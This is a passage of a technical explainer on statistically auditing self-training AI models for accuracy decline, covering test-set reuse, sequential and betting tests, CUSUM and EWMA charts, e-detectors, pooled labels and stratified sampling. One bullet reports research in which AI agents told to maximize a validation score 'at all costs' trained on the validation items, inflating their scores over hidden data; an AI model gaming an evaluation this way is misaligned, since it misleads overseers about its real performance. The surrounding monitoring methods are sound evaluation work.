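Researchers have reused the same public benchmarks for years with surprisingly little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) summarizes studies that followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets still did better on the new ones. The paper's explanation is that models resemble one another, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set than testing the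 same number of unrelated models.

More recent experiments had similar results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings by their test scores. This inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but only mildly compared with other sources of noise, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. They drew the settings at random, so the experiment covers choosing among candidates but not building new ones from earlier results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyzed earlier searches for good settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them.

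Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied adaptive search in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by having AI agents improve models on eight tasks. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task and saw a validation score after each. Those scores stayed close to the scores on hidden data throughout. The agents did equally well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. A new agent could usually match the results from a description of the successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, so these strategies contained little information about particular validation items.

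The experiment by Sun and colleagues also shows that false promotions don't necessarily ruin the final result. Taking the highest score led to 75 false promotions, but the average final gain was as large as with REUSE.

This evidence is reassuring for large test sets, since those in the study by Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 items. In the forest experiment, taking the highest score overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 with 10,000. If the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about 1.4 points with 200 items, which is more than slow drift typically causes in one round. A loop that uses audit verdicts to pick its training examples could also absorb far more detail than a 32-token description can hold.

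With a few hundred labels per round, a new sample is safer than a reused one. Reusing a sample is reasonable if the inputs are stable, the sample has thousands of items, and the only feedback the loop receives is whether an alarm occurred.

### When to retire audit items

The following rules keep an audit separate from the loop:

- **Remove audit inputs from the training pool before the round begins.** This matters even if the human labels stay secret. A loop that trains on its own answers to an input changes how the model handles that input, so the result no longer represents other inputs.
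- **Set a limit on reuse in advance.** The system built by Renggli and colleagues asks for a new test set once the old one has supported the planned number of tests. In a stricter mode, it also retires the set the first time a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen nothing but failures, so there are few possible histories, and 2,536 labels are enough for up to 32 tests instead of 6,279. An audit for declines could likewise retire its sample at the first alarm.
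- **Retire an item when its individual result influences training.** If a developer reads the failures and adds similar examples to the training data, those failures can no longer provide an independent measure of the next checkpoint.
- **Use retired items for development.** *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. The developer can then use it to compare training settings. The verdicts already collected still describe the old checkpoints and can contribute to evidence pooled across rounds.
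- **Never return an item to the audit after training on it.** The same applies to close variants, such as other problems from the same template. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents full access to the validation items and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Many trained on those items, and their validation scores kept rising while performance on hidden data stalled or fell. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one.

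## Can an audit stop as soon as the evidence is clear?

New labels in every round are expensive, and people usually produce them one at a time. Suppose a model used to get 10% of inputs wrong, and the latest checkpoint gets 13 of the first 50 wrong. The developer would rather halt the loop at once than pay for another 200 labels. The tests described so far don't allow stopping early, because their false alarm rates hold only for a sample size chosen in advance.

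Sequential tests remain valid when the developer checks the result after every label. They need far fewer labels than a fixed sample to catch a large decline, but the simplest kind needs more when the model has not declined.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Suppose the error rate is still 10%, and the developer applies an ordinary 5% test after every label. The test would raise an alarm at two errors in the first three labels, three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20. Each result has a probability below 5%, but the chance of at least one is about 9%. An early run of bad luck ends the audit before later labels can offset it.

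Statisticians use the term peeking for checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant. The false alarm rate rises with the number of checks. It reaches 26.1% in an example from *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that tests for significance after every observation. If labelling and testing never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be certain. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson, a statistician, showed that even ten checks can raise a 5% false alarm rate to nearly 20%.

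McPherson's remedy is to use a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of test for AI models. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. But the developer must set the maximum number of checks in advance, and the calculation treats results as normally distributed, which is risky after only a few labels.

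### Wald's test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that allows a check after every label. It compares two hypotheses, which here are that the error rate is still 10% and that it has risen to 15%. The score is the probability of the labels so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. It starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944.

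The developer stops the audit and raises an alarm if the score rises above an upper boundary, or stops without an alarm if it falls below a lower one. For a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, Wald's approximations give an upper boundary of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and a lower boundary of 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21.

This sequential probability ratio test takes about 156 labels on average if the error rate has risen to 15%, and about 123 if it is still 10%. The fixed test needs 252 in both cases. (The last label usually carries the score a little past the boundary, which adds roughly 5 to 10% to the averages in this section.)

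### The betting test

A betting test treats the score as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the model makes more errors than the developer tolerates. After each label, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + *b*(*L* − *t*)

Here *L* is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, *t* is the tolerated error rate, and *b* is the size of the bet. The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the false alarm rate of 5%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops the general theory, which also covers scores between 0 and 1.

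With *t* at 10%, the bet can range from 0, which risks nothing, to just under 10, where one correct answer would wipe out almost all the wealth. If the developer expects an error rate of *q*, the best bet is (*q* − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *t*)). When *q* is 15%, this is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. A wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a correct one by 0.944, the same factors as in Wald's test.

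The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar, never goes into debt and only gets fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Suppose 1,000 developers audit healthy models, each starting with one dollar and stopping at 20. Their combined wealth cannot exceed 1,000 dollars on average, because the bets don't favour them. If more than 50 of them reached 20 dollars on average, those developers alone would hold more than 1,000 dollars. This argument doesn't depend on the number of labels or on when anyone looks at the results.

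Statisticians call a quantity like this wealth an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use e-values to stop AI agents partway through tasks that they are likely to fail. They also show that the ratio in Wald's test grows faster, on average, than any other valid score when the second hypothesis is true. Growth here means the average change in the logarithm of wealth per label:

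growth = *q* ln(1 + *b*(1 − *t*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *bt*)

The average number of labels before an alarm is about ln(20) divided by this growth. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If the true error rate is 15%, the growth is 0.0122 and the average is 3.00/0.0122, or roughly 245 labels. If the true error rate is 20%, the best bet is 1.11 and the average falls to about 67 labels.

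Individual audits vary widely around these averages. At an error rate of 15%, half of all audits raise the alarm within about 190 labels, but roughly one in ten takes more than 500.

The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses each bet before seeing the label it applies to, and people label the inputs in random order. If they start with the hardest inputs, the wealth can reach 20 even though the model is fine. The tolerated rate must also allow for label errors. In the earlier example, where labellers misjudge 10% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, a healthy model appears to get 18% of outputs wrong, so *t* should be 18%. Detecting the five-point drop then takes about 580 labels on average.

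### How to bet when the size of the decline is unknown

A developer rarely knows in advance how far accuracy has fallen, and a badly chosen bet can delay the alarm. If the developer expects an error rate of 20% and it is really 15%, the average number of labels needed to raise the alarm rises from 245 to about 780. If it is really 14%, the wealth shrinks on average and the alarm may never come. Betting too little is safer than betting too much, at least in this example.

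| Bet | Average labels if the error rate is 15% | Average labels if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 245 | 85 |
| 1.11 | 780 | 67 |
| Half the starting wealth on each | at most 300 | at most 83 |

A simple solution, shown in the last row, is to split the starting wealth between two bets, let each half grow separately and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20. In the worst case, one half has to reach 20 alone, so it must grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20. This takes few extra labels because wealth grows exponentially. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) split the wealth over four bets in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, and Zhou and colleagues average over a continuous range of bets. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer cannot instead run several bets and afterwards count only the most successful one.

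The developer can also learn the bet from the labels. After each label, the developer estimates the error rate as (errors + ½)/(labels + 1) and makes the best bet for that estimate. After 4 errors in 20 labels, the estimate is 21% and the next bet is about 1.3. If the estimate is below the tolerated rate, the developer bets nothing. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses this estimate, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, in a betting method for testing image classifiers.

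### Confidence sequences

An alarm shows that accuracy has fallen, but not by how much. The developer can't rely on an ordinary 95% confidence interval to estimate the drop, because its guarantee may fail if the results determine when labelling stops (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every label, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true accuracy.

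Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct such an interval by playing many betting games at once, one for each possible accuracy. In the game for 90%, the gambler bets that the true accuracy is not 90%. If it is 90%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The interval contains every accuracy for which the gambler's money has not yet reached that level.

In one simple version, the gambler spreads the starting wealth evenly over all possible error rates. If 85 of the first 100 labeled answers are correct, the interval contains every accuracy that would produce exactly 85 correct answers with a probability above 1 in 2,020 (20 × 101). This interval runs from 71% to 94%. The Wilson interval for the same result is narrower, from 77% to 91%, but it is valid only if the developer decided in advance to stop at 100 labels.

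Better betting strategies can narrow the interval. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their betting intervals were much narrower than those from older methods. They also give a simpler formula that is quick to compute but less precise. Balachandran used this formula, and the intervals missed the true difference between two models in only 0.02% of audits, although the design allowed 5%. This suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary, so a betting version would probably need fewer labels.

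That result assumes stable inputs, but inputs could shift during an audit that takes weeks. When Balachandran changed the mix of inputs during the audit, the intervals missed the moving average of the difference 6.4% of the time under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation on recent data reduced these miss rates to about 0.01% and 6.5%.

### PACE

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies a paired betting test to AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. It replaces the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small set of problems. PACE works as follows:

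1. The agent proposes a change to its instructions.
2. The old and new versions answer the same problems, up to 40 of them, and a program marks the answers.
3. As in McNemar's test, only flips count. If only the new version is right, the wealth grows by half. If only the old one is right, it falls by half.
4. The agent adopts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the problems run out first, it keeps the old version.

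ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models solving school math problems. In one experiment, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful one, so removing it was a real improvement. ZayxShawn checked every adopted change on 120 separate problems and counted it as false if accuracy did not rise.

| Model | Rule | Changes adopted per run | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Keep any higher score | 3.4 | 42% |
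| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | Keep any higher score | 3.0 | 30% |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% |

PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early, for example 1,712 instead of 2,080 with the smaller model. In a second experiment, the agents' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. The usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of which were false, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE adopted at most one change in every three runs.

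These results support using a statistical test, but they are weaker evidence for stopping early. A paired test with a fixed sample size made the same decisions in the first experiment and did almost as well in the second. The planted improvement was also very large, at 57 to 74 points. With 40 problems and this bet, PACE can adopt a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, which is a gain of at least 20 points on those problems. When ZayxShawn planted an 18-point improvement, PACE gained only 14 points on average.

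To detect a decline, a developer can reverse the test and bet on broken items. In the running example, where a round breaks 7% of items and repairs 2%, PACE's bet would raise an alarm after an average of about 19 flips, or 206 inputs. If people label only the inputs on which the two checkpoints disagree, reaching the alarm takes about 25 labels.

### One decision or a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests 20 useless changes could adopt one on average without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't account for PACE's reuse of the same problems.

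Like REUSE, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) and Wu and colleagues protect a whole run by giving each successive test a smaller share of one error budget. One schedule that Wu and colleagues use gives test number *k* 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so the tenth test gets 0.045% and its wealth must reach 2,200. In the running example, that higher threshold raises the average number of labels from 245 to about 630.

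In 40-round simulations by Wu and colleagues, separate 5% tests accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 3.4 to 4.0% of runs. The shared budget cut this to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes with no effect, and the stricter tests also rejected more real improvements. With at most 512 observations per test, the chance of detecting a modest gain fell from 29% at the 5% level to 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth test.

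### What early stopping costs

A betting test has no fixed maximum sample size, so the developer can't know in advance how many labels an audit will need. Capping it at 252 labels keeps the false alarm rate within 5%, but the power to detect the five-point drop falls from 80% to a little under two-thirds. Restoring 80% power takes a cap of about 370 labels. An audit of a declining model would then use about 210 labels on average, but an audit of a healthy one would nearly always reach the cap. If the model is healthy in most rounds, the developer would use more labels in total than with fixed samples of 252.

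Stopping at an alarm also exaggerates the decline. With a bet of 0.56, an alarm at the 50th label requires 13 errors, an observed rate of 26%, even if the true rate is 15%. An alarm at the 100th label requires 19 errors, or 19%. The developer should therefore report a confidence sequence with the alarm, or label a separate sample to estimate the new accuracy.

As with fixed samples, the absence of an alarm does not prove safety. To certify safety, the developer also needs a bet that the error rate is below 15%. Zhou and colleagues combine bets in this way to classify an update as better, worse or practically unchanged.

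In the running example, the wealth from the best second bet is 1 divided by the wealth from the first. The developer can therefore follow a single score, raising an alarm if it reaches 20 and certifying that accuracy has fallen by less than five points if it drops to 1/20. This is Wald's test again, with a lower boundary strict enough to count as proof. The test needs about 250 labels on average for an unchanged model and 220 for one that has fallen to 85%, while a fixed sample with similar protection against both mistakes needs about 470. The average is highest, at about 390 labels, for a model in between, with about 87.6% accuracy, which may get either verdict.

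## How can evidence from many small audits be added up across rounds?

Some developers can afford only a few dozen labels per round. Suppose people label 40 outputs from every new checkpoint, and one round of training raises the model's error rate from 10% to 15%. If the developer raises an alarm at 8 or more errors, a model with a 10% error rate triggers it in 4% of rounds, and a model with a 15% error rate triggers it in only 24%.

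If the damage lasts, every later audit contains some evidence of it, and nine rounds provide 360 labels. But the developer doesn't know which round the decline began in, and labels from earlier rounds would dilute the evidence. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection, and factories have long used its methods to notice when a machine starts producing more defects.

### Average run length and detection delay

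A developer who tests every round at a 5% false alarm rate will eventually get a false alarm. The tests will also eventually catch any lasting decline, so the false alarm rate and power of a single audit are of little use for judging the whole series. Developers can instead use the average run length, which is the mean number of rounds until an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the number of rounds between the start of a decline and the alarm.

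*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) shows that separate tests at a false alarm rate of α, each on new labels, run for an average of at least 1/α rounds before a false alarm. At 5%, that is 20 rounds. To get an average of at least 100 rounds from separate audits of 40 labels, the developer would have to raise an alarm only at 10 or more errors in a single audit. False alarms would then come about every 200 rounds, but detecting the five-point drop would take 15 rounds on average.

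Even with an average of 100 rounds before a false alarm, separate tests have about a 10% chance of raising one in the first ten rounds. The developer could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that the delay then grows with the length of the healthy period. For example, suppose a new betting test starts in each round *k* with an error allowance of 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)), as in the shared budget described earlier. With 40 labels per round, the test that starts in round 1 needs about 8 rounds to detect the five-point drop, and the one that starts in round 100 needs about 25.

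### CUSUM

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, trace the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a decline and never falls below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + 0.405 × errors − 0.057 × correct answers)

The two numbers are the natural logarithms of the factors in Wald's test, which are 1.5 for an error and 0.944 for a correct answer. In a round of 40 labels, four errors lower the score by 0.44, five leave it almost unchanged, and six raise it by 0.49.

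Resetting the score to zero makes it unnecessary to know when a decline began. Without the reset, a long healthy period would push the score far below zero, and a later decline would first have to make up that deficit.

In the example below, the error rate rises to 15% in round 5. The CUSUM alarm threshold is 4.605, for reasons given later. The last column is for the EWMA chart.

| Round | Errors in 40 | CUSUM score | EWMA |
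|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.49 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.95 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.98 | 11.9% |
| 7 | 8 | 2.39 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 1.96 | 12.8% |
| 9 | 6 | 2.45 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.47 | 13.1% |
| 11 | 7 | 3.43 | 14.0% |
| 12 | 6 | 3.92 | 14.2% |
| 13 | 8 | 5.33 (alarm) | 15.3% (alarm) |

No audit in the table has more than eight errors, so a rule that required ten errors in a single round would not have been triggered in any of these rounds.

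### EWMA

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also combines old and new audits. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* credits it to S. W. Roberts, who introduced it in 1959 as the geometric moving average. After each round, the developer computes

new average = *λ* × this round's error rate + (1 − *λ*) × old average

In the table, *λ* is 0.2 and the average starts at 10%. The latest round has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. After many rounds, this average is as precise as a simple average of 360 labels.

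For the alarm limit, SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives a formula that, with the usual multiplier of 3, becomes

limit = *p*₀ + 3 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) × √(*λ* / (*n*(2 − *λ*)))

With a healthy error rate *p*₀ of 10% and *n* = 40 labels per round, the limit is 14.7%, though slightly lower in the first few rounds. The average crosses the limit in round 13, the same round as the CUSUM alarm.

An EWMA is easier to read than a CUSUM because it is itself an error rate, but it has no reset. If the model improves to a 5% error rate for a while, the average falls towards 5%. After a jump to 15%, the average takes about three rounds to climb back to 10%, while a CUSUM at zero starts responding immediately.

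Both charts detect a sudden collapse at the first audit. With 32 errors in 40, the CUSUM score rises by 12.5 and the EWMA rises from 10% to 24%. If the error rate instead drifts up by one percentage point per round, the CUSUM alarm typically comes after eight or nine rounds, when the rate has reached 18 or 19%.

### How long the alarm takes

Shin and colleagues prove that raising an alarm when the score reaches ln *A* guarantees an average of at least *A* rounds before a false alarm. For 100 rounds, the threshold is ln 100 = 4.605. At an error rate of 15%, the score rises by an average of 0.49 per round, so detection takes about 4.605/0.49, or a little over nine rounds.

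That is an estimate. Shin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average delay, which holds wherever the score stands when the decline begins:

average delay ≤ ln *A* / *D* + *V* / *D*² + 1

*D* and *V* are the mean and variance of the change in the score per round after the decline. Here *D* is 0.49 and *V* is 1.09, so the limit is 9.4 + 4.6 + 1, or about 15 rounds.

The chart catches larger drops sooner. If the error rate rises to 20%, the score gains about 1.4 per round and the delay is three or four rounds. A rise to only 12% lowers the score slightly on average, so this chart mostly misses it. A developer who wants to catch two-point drops needs to set the two numbers in the formula for a smaller decline and accept a longer delay.

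### Guaranteed and simulated thresholds

The guaranteed threshold of 4.605 is higher than necessary. By direct calculation, it gives an average of roughly 650 rounds between false alarms in this example, far more than the guaranteed 100. A developer can instead simulate thousands of healthy loops and choose the lowest threshold that gives an average of 100. That threshold is about 2.9, and it cuts the detection delay from nine or ten rounds to about six.

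Such a simulation is easy to trust for independent right-or-wrong labels, because the worst healthy case is an error rate of 10% in every round. It is harder to trust for graded scores, such as marks out of ten for an essay, because the developer would have to know how a healthy model's marks vary. Nguyen and Wang note that thresholds found by simulation hold only under the simulation's assumptions.

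Neither threshold protects against a wrong baseline. If the healthy error rate is 12% instead of the assumed 10%, the guaranteed threshold gives a false alarm about every 50 rounds and the simulated one about every 20. Labellers who become slightly stricter could cause the same problem, and a cumulative chart would add up their extra rejections across rounds.

### E-detectors

The guarantee comes from a general method that Shin and colleagues call an e-detector. Suppose a new gambler arrives in every round with one dollar and bets, as in the betting test, that the model has been worse since that round. If nothing has changed, the bets don't favour any gambler. After *t* rounds the gamblers have brought in *t* dollars in total, so their combined money is on average at most *t* dollars.

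The developer raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches 100 dollars. Since their average total wealth can't exceed the number of rounds, the alarm takes at least 100 rounds on average. This also holds if the healthy error rate varies from round to round, as long as it never exceeds 10%.

CUSUM follows only the richest gambler, and its score is the logarithm of that gambler's wealth. Adding up everyone's wealth gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which has an equally simple rule:

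new total = (old total + 1) × 1.5^errors × 0.944^correct answers

The sum is never less than its largest part, so at the same threshold this alarm never comes later than the CUSUM alarm. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend using the sum when the developer uses the guaranteed threshold. With the data in the table, the sum is 37 in round 7, 44 in round 10 and 116 in round 11, so this alarm comes two rounds earlier than the CUSUM alarm.

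If the size of the decline is unknown, the developer can run several versions with different bets and average their totals. Shin and colleagues tested this on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's wins and losses from 2010 to 2018. They looked for a rise in win rate from at most 49% to at least 51%, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

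They also simulated a success rate that rose from 50% to 60%. A CUSUM given the new rate and an exact threshold had the shortest worst-case delay, about 91 observations. The averaged Shiryaev–Roberts method did well without being given the new rate, and it was sometimes faster when the change came late.

### Choosing a reference level when the model should improve

A factory machine is usually meant to keep performing at the same level, so the reference level is fixed. A self-training model is supposed to improve, so it may decline from its best level and still be better than it was at the start. If training cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% and the rate then rises back to 10%, the chart above will not flag the decline.

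The developer can compare each checkpoint with a fixed floor, the best past checkpoint or the previous one. Suppose a loop raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and accuracy then falls by one point per round.

| Rounds of decline | True accuracy | Compared with a floor of 80% | Compared with the best checkpoint | Compared with the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 9 points above | 1 point below | 1 point below |
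| 5 | 85% | 5 points above | 5 points below | 1 point below |
| 10 | 80% | equal | 10 points below | 1 point below |

**A fixed floor** suits a developer who needs a minimum standard. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test for medical AI, which checks whether performance has fallen more than a set tolerance below its pre-deployment level. A floor can't show that a loop is losing gains it made after the floor was set.

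Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one misses the slow drift almost completely, even with a CUSUM chart. Franck and colleagues explain that these charts usually subtract an allowance equal to half the change they should detect. For a five-point drop, the allowance is 2.5 points per round. A drift of one point per round is smaller than that, so the score stays near zero while accuracy falls from 90% to 70% over 20 rounds. If each checkpoint is instead compared with a fixed reference of 90%, the drop exceeds the allowance from the third round on, and the excess grows every round.

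An average of all past rounds has a milder form of the same weakness, and Franck and colleagues report that software for detecting such changes often uses this kind of average. As accuracy falls, the average falls too, about half as fast. The average also lags behind the model after an improvement, so a checkpoint can be well below its recent best and still be above the average.

The best past checkpoint is the most sensitive reference, but the developer can easily overestimate its accuracy. If ten checkpoints all have 90% accuracy and each gets an audit of 40 labels, the highest score will be nearly 97% on average. Later checkpoints that are just as accurate will then seem to have declined by about seven points. To avoid this, the developer can save the best checkpoint and run it again on each round's new inputs.

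This also makes the comparison paired. In the earlier example, where 7% of items break and 2% are repaired, each broken item adds 0.44 to the CUSUM score and each repaired one subtracts 0.81. With 40 inputs per round, the score rises by about 0.59 per round and reaches 4.605 after about eight rounds. If each question has a single correct answer, people need to label only the inputs on which the checkpoints disagree. These make up 12% of inputs (the 9% that break or are repaired, plus 3% where the checkpoints give different wrong answers), so people would label about five per round.

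A new checkpoint should become the reference only after a test shows that it is better. Otherwise, during a slow decline, a lucky audit could make a slightly worse checkpoint the new reference, and the chart would lose the evidence it had collected.

### Average risk over a sequence of models

A different approach tracks the model's average performance since monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, studied fixed models whose inputs change. They define the running risk as the average expected loss over all inputs so far, which for right-or-wrong labels is the average error rate. The developer sets a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and proceeds as follows:

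1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the original error rate from a labelled sample.
2. After each new batch of labels, compute a lower bound on the running risk from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the inputs keep changing. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a classifier distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at ten points. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently triggered the alarm.

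Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the method to models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled inputs after deployment, which is close to self-training. The running risk now averages over different models, each tested on the inputs of its own time:

running risk after *t* rounds = (risk of model 1 in round 1 + … + risk of model *t* in round *t*) / *t*

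They deliberately made an image classifier collapse by setting its learning rate too high, until it put every image in the same class. Their monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The monitor used the model's own uncertainty in place of labels, which requires an assumption about how uncertainty relates to errors, and only labels can check that assumption.

A running average can be slow to reveal a decline because it gives good rounds from long ago as much weight as the latest ones. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 20 rounds and then 15%, and the tolerance is two points. Even with unlimited labels, the average passes 12% only after 14 bad rounds. After 100 good rounds, it takes 67. If the tolerance is five points, the average never passes the 15% threshold. A collapse to an 80% error rate is caught much sooner, in about three rounds after 100 good ones with the two-point tolerance.

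Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does more harm than a false one, and suggest controlling the average run length instead, which is the average number of rounds before a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to do this that Gary Lorden published in 1971. The developer starts a new test in every round and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, the average run length is at least 100 rounds. Tests that start after the decline use no data from before it, so a long healthy period no longer delays the alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-point method to the same problem and finds shorter delays when the rise in risk is larger.

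The running average is still the right measure if the developer wants to know how well the loop has served its users overall.

### How old can pooled labels be?

Sometimes the developer has too few new labels to estimate the current error rate. Adding labels from earlier rounds reduces the sampling error, but those labels describe earlier checkpoints.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, faced this problem with bank transactions, where investigators may take a long time to establish which ones were fraudulent. Deng's method adds a penalty for age to the usual upper bound:

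upper bound on current risk = statistical upper bound from the pooled labels + *L* × average age of the labels

*L* is the largest increase in risk per period that the developer considers possible. If labels arrive after *d* periods and the developer pools labels from *W* periods, the pooled labels are on average *d* + (*W* − 1)/2 periods old.

For a self-training loop, suppose labels arrive at once, 10% of the pooled answers are wrong, and the error rate can rise by at most one point per round. With 40 labels per round and a 5% chance of error in the statistical bound, the results are:

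| Rounds pooled | Labels | Sampling margin | Age penalty | Upper bound on current error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15.3 points | 0 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 8.0 points | 1.0 point | 19.0% |
| 6 | 240 | 5.4 points | 2.5 points | 17.9% |
| 10 | 400 | 4.1 points | 4.5 points | 18.6% |
| 20 | 800 | 2.8 points | 9.5 points | 22.3% |

Six rounds give the lowest bound. If the error rate can rise by only half a point per round, nine or ten rounds are best. The developer has to choose the number of rounds before seeing the errors, because choosing whichever number gives the lowest bound afterwards would make the bound too low.

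The result depends heavily on *L*, which can't be estimated from the old labels. Deng proves that without some limit on how fast risk can change, the old labels guarantee nothing about the current risk. In a simulation where the current risk was 5% above the permitted limit, the method wrongly approved automation in at most 4% of cases when *L* was correct, but in 61% when *L* was half its true value. Setting *L* too high was safe, but at 1.5 times its true value, the chance of approving a safe system fell from 29.5% to 1.2%.

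In a self-training loop, assuming a limit of one point per round is plausible for slow drift but wrong for a sudden collapse. A developer who pools old labels should therefore also check each round's 40 labels separately, since 40 are enough to catch a collapse.

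## Should the labels be aimed at rare or hard inputs?

When an audit draws inputs at random, most of its labels go to questions the model nearly always gets right. If training makes the model worse only on hard questions, few of those labels help detect the decline. In the example below, a developer who samples hard inputs more often can catch such a decline with less than a twentieth as many labels as random sampling needs. But labeling only hard inputs misses a decline anywhere else, and in a self-training loop it isn't obvious which inputs are hard.

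### Stratified sampling

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A random sample of 250 inputs contains 25 hard ones on average, but could easily contain anywhere from 16 to 34. A sample with too many hard inputs makes the model look worse than it is.

In stratified sampling, the developer decides in advance how many inputs to draw from each group, or stratum, which removes this source of luck. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the inputs, here 225 easy and 25 hard. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives more labels to strata where the verdicts vary more:

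labels in a stratum ∝ share of inputs × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

This comes to 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 for the easy inputs and 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.046 for the hard ones. The hard inputs therefore get about 27% of the labels, or 67 out of 250.

The sample now contains far too many hard inputs, so the developer has to reweight the results. If people find 4 errors in the 183 easy outputs and 20 in the 67 hard ones, the raw error rate is 24/250 = 9.6%, about twice the true rate. Multiplying each stratum's error rate by its share of the inputs gives 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 29.9%, or about 5.0%. The same bias affects labels a developer originally bought for training. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) warn in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* that error rates are systematically too pessimistic when people label the inputs on which a model is least certain.

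The variance of the reweighted estimate is the sum, over the strata, of share² × error rate × (1 − error rate) / labels. With 250 labels, it gives:

| Design | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error | Variance compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 225 | about 25 | 1.35 points | |
| Proportional allocation | 225 | 25 | 1.24 points | 15% lower |
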